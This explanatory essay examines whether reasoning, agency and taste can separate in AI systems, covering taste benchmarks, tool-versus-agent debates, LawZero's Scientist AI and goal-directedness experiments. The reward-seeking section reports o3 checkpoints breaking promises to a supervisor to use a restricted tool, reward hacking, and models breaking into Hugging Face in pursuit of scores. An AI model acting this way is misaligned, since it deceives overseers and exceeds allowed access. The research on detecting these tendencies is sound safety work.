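# Whether reasoning ability, agency and evaluative taste can come apart in AI systems

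## What are reasoning, agency and taste, and what would it mean for them to come apart?

An AI system may have different amounts of reasoning ability, agency and evaluative taste. *Reasoning ability* is how well a system reaches correct conclusions on problems that someone sets for it. *Agency* is the capacity and tendency to choose and carry out actions over time in pursuit of a goal. *Evaluative taste* is the ability to tell better from worse when no quick, definite check exists. AI systems have become very good at reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether this strength also produces agency and taste.

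A traveller who works out from a timetable whether a tight connection is possible is reasoning. She shows agency when she decides to visit a cousin abroad, books the trains, and rebooks when a strike cancels one. An editor who reads forty manuscripts and picks the one worth printing is exercising taste, since the sales and reviews that might vindicate the choice are at least a year away. The AI cases look similar. A chatbot reasons when it solves a riddle. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) illustrates agency with a system that, when asked for a cinema ticket, looks up showtimes and reviews, considers what the user has liked before, and buys the ticket. A model exercises taste when it reads two research proposals and picks the one more worth funding.

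Three hypothetical systems illustrate how these abilities could exist separately. The *solver* answers any well-posed question in mathematics or law at expert level but does nothing between questions. The *plodder* works at its goal for weeks and retries after every failure, but it makes elementary mistakes and will follow a bad plan to the end. The *critic* ranks business plans and half-finished proofs better than almost any human but cannot write a passable plan or proof itself.

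Whether these systems can be built matters for both AI safety and forecasts of AI progress. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals, as a safer alternative to agents. This is a version of the solver, and the plan fails if strong reasoning always brings agency. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treats one kind of taste, skill at choosing experiments, as a multiplier on the computing power available to run them. Forecasts of how fast AI will speed up AI research therefore depend on whether that skill develops along with reasoning and agency.

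### From language model to reasoner to agent

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from hand-written rules. It takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes *pre-training*, in which developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because its training text includes documents of both kinds.

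*Post-training* then shapes the base model for use. One part of it, reinforcement learning, makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Applying it to tasks with checkable answers produced today's reasoning models. For example, the model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem, a program marks the final answers, and training shifts the network toward whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained this way write out intermediate working, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The same report gives a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

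This recipe needs an answer key. It can reward a correct proof but doesn't directly reward choosing a theorem worth proving, which is one reason to suspect that taste might lag behind reasoning. However, a model might also develop judgement while learning to produce correct answers.

A reasoning model on its own only receives and returns text. A *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop for taking repeated actions. The scaffold puts the goal and a list of tools into the model's input. When the model writes an action, such as a web search, the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a base model can serve a goal in this way. They also acknowledge that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or not, by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal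 would do and then carrying out the answers. So the whole system can have agency even when the model inside it has little.

### What people mean by agency

Some writers use "agency" to mean the power to act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" read loosely as any impetus for action. The paper distinguishes agency from autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency even if nobody supervises it. One that has a web browser but must ask permission at each step has more agency and less autonomy.

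Others use "agency" to mean having a goal at all. Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, "affordances" (how much a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. They define goal-directedness as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, though it would be slightly goal-directed if its designers gave one class double weight. Experimenters use "goal-directedness" to mean the degree to which a system uses its abilities toward a goal it has been given, which they can measure.

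The most demanding meaning is setting one's own goals, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes in its notion of autonomy. Most current AI agents don't do this. Chai and Railton observe that humans still specify the end goals, while the systems choose sub-goals and plans. *Active Inference* (2026) objects to ranking autonomy on a single scale because a robot can navigate by itself but rely on people to tell it where to go. None of these meanings requires an inner life. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, explicitly do not require mental states like a human's.

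Critics go further and deny that agency is a single natural property. They see "agent" as a convenient summary of many separate facts about how a system represents its surroundings, makes choices and regulates its own behaviour. These facts occur together in people, so calling a person an agent helps us predict what they will do, but they may not occur together in an AI system. Anyone who calls an AI system an agent will expect it to behave like a person, or like the economist's ideal of a being that maximises one consistent set of preferences.

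Chai and Railton accept about half of this. They replace the single scale with a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims toward light and anchors on a reef ranks low on this profile, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. But they see the seven as a connected "functional kind", because each makes the others more useful. They also argue that agency and intelligence evolved together, since acting produces the feedback from which a system learns. The critics seem right about the word "agency", but their point matters less for the question of whether agency and reasoning can separate. That question becomes several, which may have different answers. For example, better reasoning could bring persistence but not goal-setting.

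### What people mean by taste

"Taste" has a less settled meaning than "reasoning" or "agency". In April 2026 Anthropic described a new model as more "tasteful", and a spokesperson told Axios that this meant output closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great work. *AI's taste test*, the Axios article, also reports that the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI lacks taste, meaning that it cannot pick the best companies to invest in. Another investor, Hunter Walk, complained that the word had lost all meaning.

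Researchers define these terms in different ways. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) defines taste as agreement with experts. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and scores when it prefers the one that experienced researchers preferred. The paper estimates that human researchers agree with those labels only about 77% of the time. The definition also gives a model no credit for being right where the experts are wrong.

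*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan et al., 2026) treats taste as a form of predicting success, the ability to pick the better direction when its advantage will appear only in later work. Formally, given the history *h* of a project and candidate next steps *c*, a model with good taste picks the step with the highest expected outcome E[*U* | *h*, *c*] before any evidence comes in. Taste then depends on *U*, the chosen measure of outcome, rather than on expert opinion, so anything *U* leaves out does not count toward taste.

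Choosing worthwhile problems is the broadest meaning of taste and the hardest to score. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals based on literature available up to the end of 2025, then compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. They acknowledge that a proposal nobody pursued may still be good, so the comparison measures how closely the proposals resemble the research community's work, not their merit. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but their test supplies the problem and measures only the last two.

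The definition in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also combines judging with proposing, and the critic can only judge. *DesignTaste* (2026) distinguishes tests in which models judge work from its own test, which scores the visual designs that models produce. If taste must include producing work, the critic lacks it by definition, and we have learned nothing about AI. The choice of definition can also change whether models appear to beat humans. The best model trailed human researchers on TASTE in August 2026, while a newer one beat the human experts on TasteVal in October.

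### Three senses of coming apart

Two abilities come apart *in concept* if someone can coherently describe a system that has one and lacks the other. The solver, the plodder and the critic seem to meet this condition, but the solver can't lack taste entirely. Halfway through a long proof, no quick check shows whether a given lemma will help, so a solver of hard problems must already be able to tell promising steps from unpromising ones, which is taste by the definition above. The solver can still coherently lack taste about matters outside the problem, such as which theorem is worth the effort.

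Reasoning, agency and taste come apart *in measurement* if a test of one does not mostly measure another. In TasteVal, the model under evaluation only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code, so that weak programming is not mistaken for weak taste. Tests can fail to separate abilities in this way. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports three failed attempts to test whether comprehension and production dissociate in language models. In the first, both scores came from the same next-word probabilities, and no model could logically fall into the category "produces but does not comprehend". A later attempt removed components one at a time to see whether any removal damaged one ability more than the other, but its measures of selectivity turned out to track how badly each removal had damaged the model overall.

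The third sense concerns whether engineers can build a system in which these abilities are separate, and keep them separate. They might be able to build the solver, but it might not stay a solver for long, because it takes little software to run it in a loop and turn it into an agent.

Showing that two abilities are separate in one sense does not show that they are separate in the others. Vocabulary and shoe size are distinct, but they rise together among primary school pupils, so it would be hard to separate them in a survey of those pupils. Reasoning and agency scores could likewise rise together across AI models simply because developers train each new model harder on both.

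### What a dissociation proves

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with brains, and their standard tool is the *dissociation*, in which one ability is present or changes while another is absent or stays fixed. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts the classic example from language. Damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. Either finding alone is a single dissociation. Together they make a *double dissociation*, which shows the separation in both directions. The method does not require brain damage. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* states it for any experimental factor that affects one task but not another.

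A single dissociation, in which a model does well on one test and badly on another, is weak evidence that the tests measure separate abilities, because the second test may be harder. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, models at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks, scored near chance on TASTE. The models may have agency without taste, or judging proposals may demand more of some general capability than the agentic tests do. The 92 pairs may also be too few to tell, since they leave an uncertainty of roughly ten percentage points either way.

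A double dissociation rules out general capability as the sole explanation. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof by Schmidt and Biafora that applies directly to AI models. Suppose one underlying quantity *p* drives both a reasoning score, *C* = *f*(*p*), and a taste score, *D* = *g*(*p*), and that neither score ever falls when *p* rises. If model B clearly beats model A on reasoning but A clearly beats B on taste, each must have more *p* than the other, which is impossible. No theory with a single *p* of this kind can therefore explain both results. The solver and the plodder would make such a pair for reasoning and agency.

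The proof shows that more than one factor is involved, but not what the factors are. One of them might be familiarity with the test format. The proof also doesn't show that the abilities occupy separate parts of the system. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of work in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks that have no separable components, and *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that behaviour alone does not reveal a model's internal organisation. This matters a great deal to someone mapping the brain, but less to someone who wants to know whether a strong reasoner will also be a persistent agent, because that question is about which combinations occur.

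### Why a low score is not an absence

All of this assumes that scores reflect abilities, which they often do not. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, its expression on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Similarly, a base model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the relevant competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) add that a model can also succeed without the competence being tested, so successes and failures are equally open to challenge. In TasteVal, two of the strongest models refused to do one of the eight tasks, and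 Jaffe and Sherburn recorded the refusals as missing data. Scoring them as zeros would have made the models appear to have worse taste.

Low scores are harder to interpret when a test measures agency. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin on which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". This works well enough for arithmetic. But on a long task where no one prompts each step, the test is partly meant to detect whether the system tries, so a low score may mean that it could not do the work or that it could but stopped early. To tell which, testers need separate evidence that the system can do each piece of the work when asked. Even then, a low score is good evidence of a missing ability only if it stays low when testers vary the prompt, the answer format, the tools and the time allowed for thinking.

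## Must a very good reasoner also be an agent?

Some researchers think engineers could build a system of any reasoning ability that answers hard questions and does nothing between them. Others expect such a system to become an agent, either because its owners will find an agent more useful or because the training that makes it reason well will also give it goals.

### Intelligence and goals

The best-known starting point is the "orthogonality thesis", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a machine far more intelligent than a human could have the final goal of curing disease or of counting grains of sand. Bostrom allowed for minor exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to represent a complicated goal. The thesis gives reason to doubt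 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then pursue it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Because it is about agents, which already have goals, it does not settle whether a reasoner needs a goal at all. Bostrom also took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, but the ends can belong to somebody else. For example, a system can work out how a traveller could reach Vienna by noon without preferring Vienna to anywhere else.

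A better argument that reasoners need goals is that reasoning itself involves choices. A system that proves a long theorem favours lines of working that lead to a proof, so every good solver is slightly goal-directed, in that it prefers one outcome to another. However, this goal concerns only the working and ends when the system reaches an answer. A chess program searches millions of positions for a winning line. More computers would help it win, but it never tries to acquire any, because it searches only chess moves. It is less clear that a general reasoner would stay within such limits, because it can reason about acquiring computers.

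### Tools, services and the pressure to automate

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that developers build very capable AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent with the same planning ability would calculate the route and then drive the car.

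Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that a route is unusually easy to show someone. A plan for developing a new drug might have thousands of steps and many side effects, and the tool would have to select which ones to mention. A user who cannot check the plan can only trust it or ignore it, and one who carries out every recommendation on trust adds little protection.

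Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a more detailed alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with a bounded budget. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and others develop new services. Together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do, including improving AI itself, without any component pursuing a goal across all of them. The services could still include an agent for customers who wanted one, but the others would not depend on it.

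The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that tools would lose out to agents. A tool that waits for human approval is slower, which matters in fields such as share trading, so companies gain by removing that step. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about each part of a problem, and these choices help it learn and reason.

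The argument about intelligence is more relevant here than the commercial argument, which is about what people will build rather than what they could build. Reasoning models partly support the argument about intelligence, since they became strong by learning from their own attempts at problems as well as from human text. But a system can choose how to think about a problem without choosing what to do in the world, and Drexler's services could work that way.

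### How a predictor becomes an agent

Suppose a predictor can only estimate how likely each outcome is if someone takes a given action, written P(*outcome* | *action*). To turn it into an agent, a programmer adds a utility function *U*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a loop that scores every available action:

score(*action*) = Σ P(*outcome* | *action*) × *U*(*outcome*)

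The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and the loop carries out the action with the highest score. For example, a travel assistant has to get its user to a wedding and can buy one of two tickets. The direct train is sometimes late. The other route is usually faster but has a tight connection, and a passenger who misses it will miss the whole wedding.

| Ticket | On time (*U* = 100) | Late (*U* = 40) | Misses wedding (*U* = 0) | Score |
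|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct train | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 82 |
| Tight connection | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 80 |

The direct train scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, and the connection scores 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the loop buys the direct ticket. Now suppose the user would be very embarrassed to arrive late and lowers the value of that outcome from 40 to 20. The direct train's score falls to 76, and the loop buys the connection instead, although the predictor's estimates haven't changed. This illustrates Bostrom's thesis on a small scale, because the programmer can replace the goal without changing the intelligence. Without *U*, the predictor's forecasts provide no basis for buying either ticket.

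The loop still lacks much of what people mean by agency. Somebody else listed the two tickets it chose between and supplied the values it used to choose. It also acts only once. If a strike cancels the train, nothing happens unless the loop observes the cancellation and runs again, which requires some memory of what it was doing. Practical scaffolds supply these parts with varying success.

Longer plans create another difficulty, because there are too many possible plans to score one by one. With 30 options at each of ten steps, there are about 590 trillion. The system has to have evaluative taste, meaning the ability to recognise which unfinished plans deserve more attention.

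The forecasts must also be causal, meaning that they predict what would happen if the loop took an action, not just what usually accompanies that action. People who travel to hospital by ambulance die more often than people who go by taxi, because they are sicker. A predictor that had learned only this correlation would lead the loop to send a heart attack patient by taxi.

### A predictor without goals of its own

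In the wedding example, the predictor supplies intelligence, the ticket-buying software supplies affordances (ways to act on the world), and *U* supplies goal-directedness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls these the three pillars of agency. The Scientist AI it proposes would keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to answering questions, and have no goals. Any agency users needed would come from separate software that people can inspect.

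This design fails if the predictor develops goals that nobody gave it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this "implicit agency" and offers a formal argument that the right training makes a dangerous form of it very unlikely. The work comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces the problem to the current practice of training models to imitate human text, which is full of human drives, and then rewarding them for answers that users approve of.

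"Epistemic contextualization" is the proposed remedy for imitation. If a seller writes on a forum that a supplement cures insomnia, ordinary pre-training teaches a network to produce similar text. The Scientist AI's dataset would instead record that a certain person made this claim on a certain date. It would record only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts. The sentence "I will never let them shut me down" would likewise become evidence about its writer rather than a pattern for the model to continue.

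The predictor must then treat "the supplement cures insomnia" as a hidden variable, a statement whose truth it must infer. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the supplement works, and that sellers would write such a post 90% of the time if it did and 60% of the time if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14%. The post barely changes the estimate because sellers have reason to write it either way. A user who asks whether the supplement works would get this probability rather than an imitation of a forum member.

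The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the whole dataset. Training must also be "consequence-invariant": it may depend on the fixed data and the starting beliefs, but not on the effects of the predictor's answers. Developers could not reward an answer because it led to a good result, or even choose between saved versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would not favour answers for having those effects. Before an answer is released, a guardrail would use the predictor to estimate the risk of specific harms, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too far above that of giving no answer.

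Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how far each is from the target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is random. *C* is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

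probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The inequality is nearly trivial, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are really small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but do not measure them. They expect *R* to be small because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. Suppose a harmful plan needs falsely reassuring answers to 20 safety questions, and an aimless predictor gives each of them one time in ten. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. But a single bias, such as a tendency to underrate every risk from new chemicals, could produce all 20. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards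 causing harm, so any concentration of dangerous predictors would have to be accidental.

Much also remains to be built and tested. There is no finished algorithm for contextualizing text. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will prevail over imitation in fields where the data contain few verified facts, which experiments still need to check. Safety is relative to the posterior, so if the dataset lacks the information needed to recognise a hazard, even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it. The proof does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

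That last exclusion matters most to critics. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best answer might include building an agent to do the research. The guardrail might withhold that answer, but then the system would be less useful. If users wrap the predictor in a loop like the one above, the proof no longer applies to the whole system, even if the predictor has no goals.

Critics also argue that a scientist has to act, because passive data often cannot show whether A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. I think this objection is weaker than it looks.

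A predictor can learn a good deal about causation without acting, because the records of other people's experiments are also data and because causes come before their effects. It could also propose experiments for people to run, though Gwern's argument implies that this would be slower than running them itself.

A predictor's stated reasons might also hide what drives its answers. In the Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer must state its reasons in sentences, and the predictor assigns each sentence a probability. A hidden strategy would either show up in the sentences or make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could hold information that it never expresses in words, but argue that sustained deception would still need the coordinated errors that their bound makes improbable.

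### Does training for reasoning create goals?

The Scientist AI proposal excludes reinforcement learning on graded answers, the usual way to train a strong reasoner. If this training also creates goals, people who want a reasoner without goals may have to give up the method that has worked best.

Training a system with rewards need not give it goals. Drexler argued in 2019 that a system can learn from rewards without valuing them, and the AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar case in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, so a model can learn to write correct proofs without representing the grader.

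A *reward-seeking* model represents the grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it expects the grader to reward. This differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) illustrates the difference with a well-known boat-racing program that went in circles collecting points. The program was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers cheating on a coding test but writes honest code because it concludes that a grader would notice.

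Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model treats as true about its grader. They trained models further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that described the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt is unreliable because capable models may recognise a test.

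In one version, the documents told one copy of a model that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a repeated step in the programming language Python, while users prefer for-loops, a longer way. A second copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as a difference between the two copies:

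grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers for-loops

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the user. Comparing two copies also controls for the possibility that reading about comprehensions makes a model write more of them, since both copies read about both styles.

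The team applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents left out the grader and set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation against each other, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

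The result was starker in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after reading that graders reward finished tasks, and 24% of the time after reading that they reward honesty. For a late checkpoint the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone.

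Højmark and colleagues also checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. The grader gap was 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. The gap changed much less in a second, weaker reward hacker. These checks make it likely that the measure tracks something real, though the strength of the trend in o3 varied between evaluations.

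The trend may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning for it to appear, or the o3 result may depend on how OpenAI trains its models.

One possible explanation is that varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Suppose each rewarded use of a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.02, and training allows at most 1,000 rewarded uses. If all the training takes place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded all 1,000 times. If the same training is spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick is rewarded only ten times, which raises its odds by about 22%. A strategy such as "work out what the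 grader wants" applies in all 100, so it can still be rewarded 1,000 times, which would raise its odds about 400-million-fold and could make it dominant even if it was extremely rare at first.

*Physics of RL* reports this pattern in a toy model, where enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They verified it across reinforcement learning set-ups and models. They aim to find the pressures that make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause.

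But doing the task as intended also works in every environment, so a variety of environments does not by itself favour reward-seeking over honest work. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, or where knowing how the grader scores answers helps a model earn a higher score. A developer with better graders might therefore get strong reasoning with less reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several things a model might pursue under this kind of selection, and that some of the others may be at least as likely.

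Reward-seeking is a form of goal-directedness but not full agency, because a solver could tailor every answer to an imagined grader and still do nothing between questions. Meinke nevertheless thinks reward-seeking can lead to action. He attributes models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to their pursuit of a high score, since training had surely never rewarded the break-in itself.

The o3 results also don't show that learning to reason produced the reward-seeking. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to use tools as well as to solve problems, so the tendency could have come from practice at taking actions. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model for the same amount of time, one only on questions with checkable answers and the other on tasks that require a series of actions, and comparing their grader gaps.

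## Do models use the reasoning they have to pursue a goal?

A model may not need goals of its own to reason, but most people who use a model give it a goal. If it fails, it may have lacked the reasoning ability or not fully used it. Researchers have designed experiments to distinguish these two explanations.

### A formula for goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities toward a given goal by comparing what it achieves with what it could have achieved:

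goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

"Random" is the average result of choosing actions at random. "Attainable" is the average result the model would get by fully using its measured abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would produce towers averaging 14 cm, fully using the model's abilities would produce an average of 18 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.5.

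A model scores 0 if it does no better than random play and 1 if it uses its abilities fully. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenters had underestimated the model's abilities. The formula doesn't include the height of the tallest possible tower, so a model that is bad at measuring can build an 18 cm tower when 19 cm is possible and still score 1, if 18 cm is the best it could do.

Everitt and colleagues designed tasks that divide into parts, then tested each part separately to find the attainable result. All the tasks take place in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. The model types a command such as "measure a" or "stack a on b", and the program returns the result. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, and the model is told in the instructions that repeated measurements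 help.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose two equal towers and build them, despite random slips and distracting text | The Cognitive Effort abilities, and building to order |
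| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All of these |

The researchers recorded each model's mistakes on the separate parts, then simulated a model that makes the same mistakes but combines the parts correctly. Suppose three blocks are actually 9, 8 and 7 cm tall, and the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.9 and +0.6 cm from the model's record at estimating heights. The simulated model estimates the heights as 8.8, 7.1 and 7.6 cm, so it stacks the first and third blocks and gets a 16 cm tower, when 17 cm was possible. The average over 10,000 such draws is the attainable result. For tasks with two towers, the simulation also considers only as many arrangements as the model listed.

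### What the block experiments found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls so small that they could have been due to chance.

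The models fell short most clearly in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but did not, and built a suboptimal pair of towers.

Models could also score high on goal-directedness without fully succeeding at the task. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well in the full task as they did when they only had to build. The two GPT-4 models built almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others in the full one, so their goal-directedness was lower. Part of this difference follows from the formula, since the more able of two models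 with the same result must get the lower score. The difference is therefore weaker evidence that ability and goal-directedness separate than it first appears.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is better evidence that the formula measures something real. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. But all of these tests used blocks, and Everitt and colleagues think that establishing goal-directedness as a general trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in many domains.

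Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better on Information Gathering when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and did worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

Conversation length could also explain the shortfalls, since models often do worse when their input is long, and a full task produces a longer conversation than a test of one ability. To check this, the team led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although the conversation was at least as long. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief. In that case, a model that measures too little is balancing the goal in the prompt against one from its training, rather than lacking goals.

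The tests of separate abilities also depend on effort, which is a harder problem. If a model stops after three measurements even when estimating a height is its whole task, the simulation treats the resulting accuracy as the model's best. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones, but they also use the number of measurements in the height test as an alternative measure of goal-directedness, so effort varies there too. A model that makes little effort on every task would get too high a score for goal-directedness, and the true differences between models may be larger than the reported ones.

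These models are now old, and the experiment left out reasoning models, which often invented the program's replies instead of waiting for them. There appears to be no direct replication on newer reasoning models, so the later evidence comes from different experiments.

### Weak motivation or a wrong map?

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that weak ability can look like weak motivation. For example, a driver who turns into a dead end because her map wrongly shows a through road is still trying to get home. Everitt and colleagues handled this problem by testing abilities separately, while Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the map the agent was using.

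The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved one square at a time towards a goal on a grid. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and the model received the whole grid as text. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict what a model represents from the numbers it computes internally. The probes predicted what each square contained with about 70% accuracy, and their estimates of the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average.

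The team then checked the model's wrong moves against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may be failures to represent the grid. A wrong map may explain a smaller share than this, because an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which suggests that the probes recover only a rough copy of whatever the model uses.

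The same model sometimes moved towards objects that were not its goal. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games.

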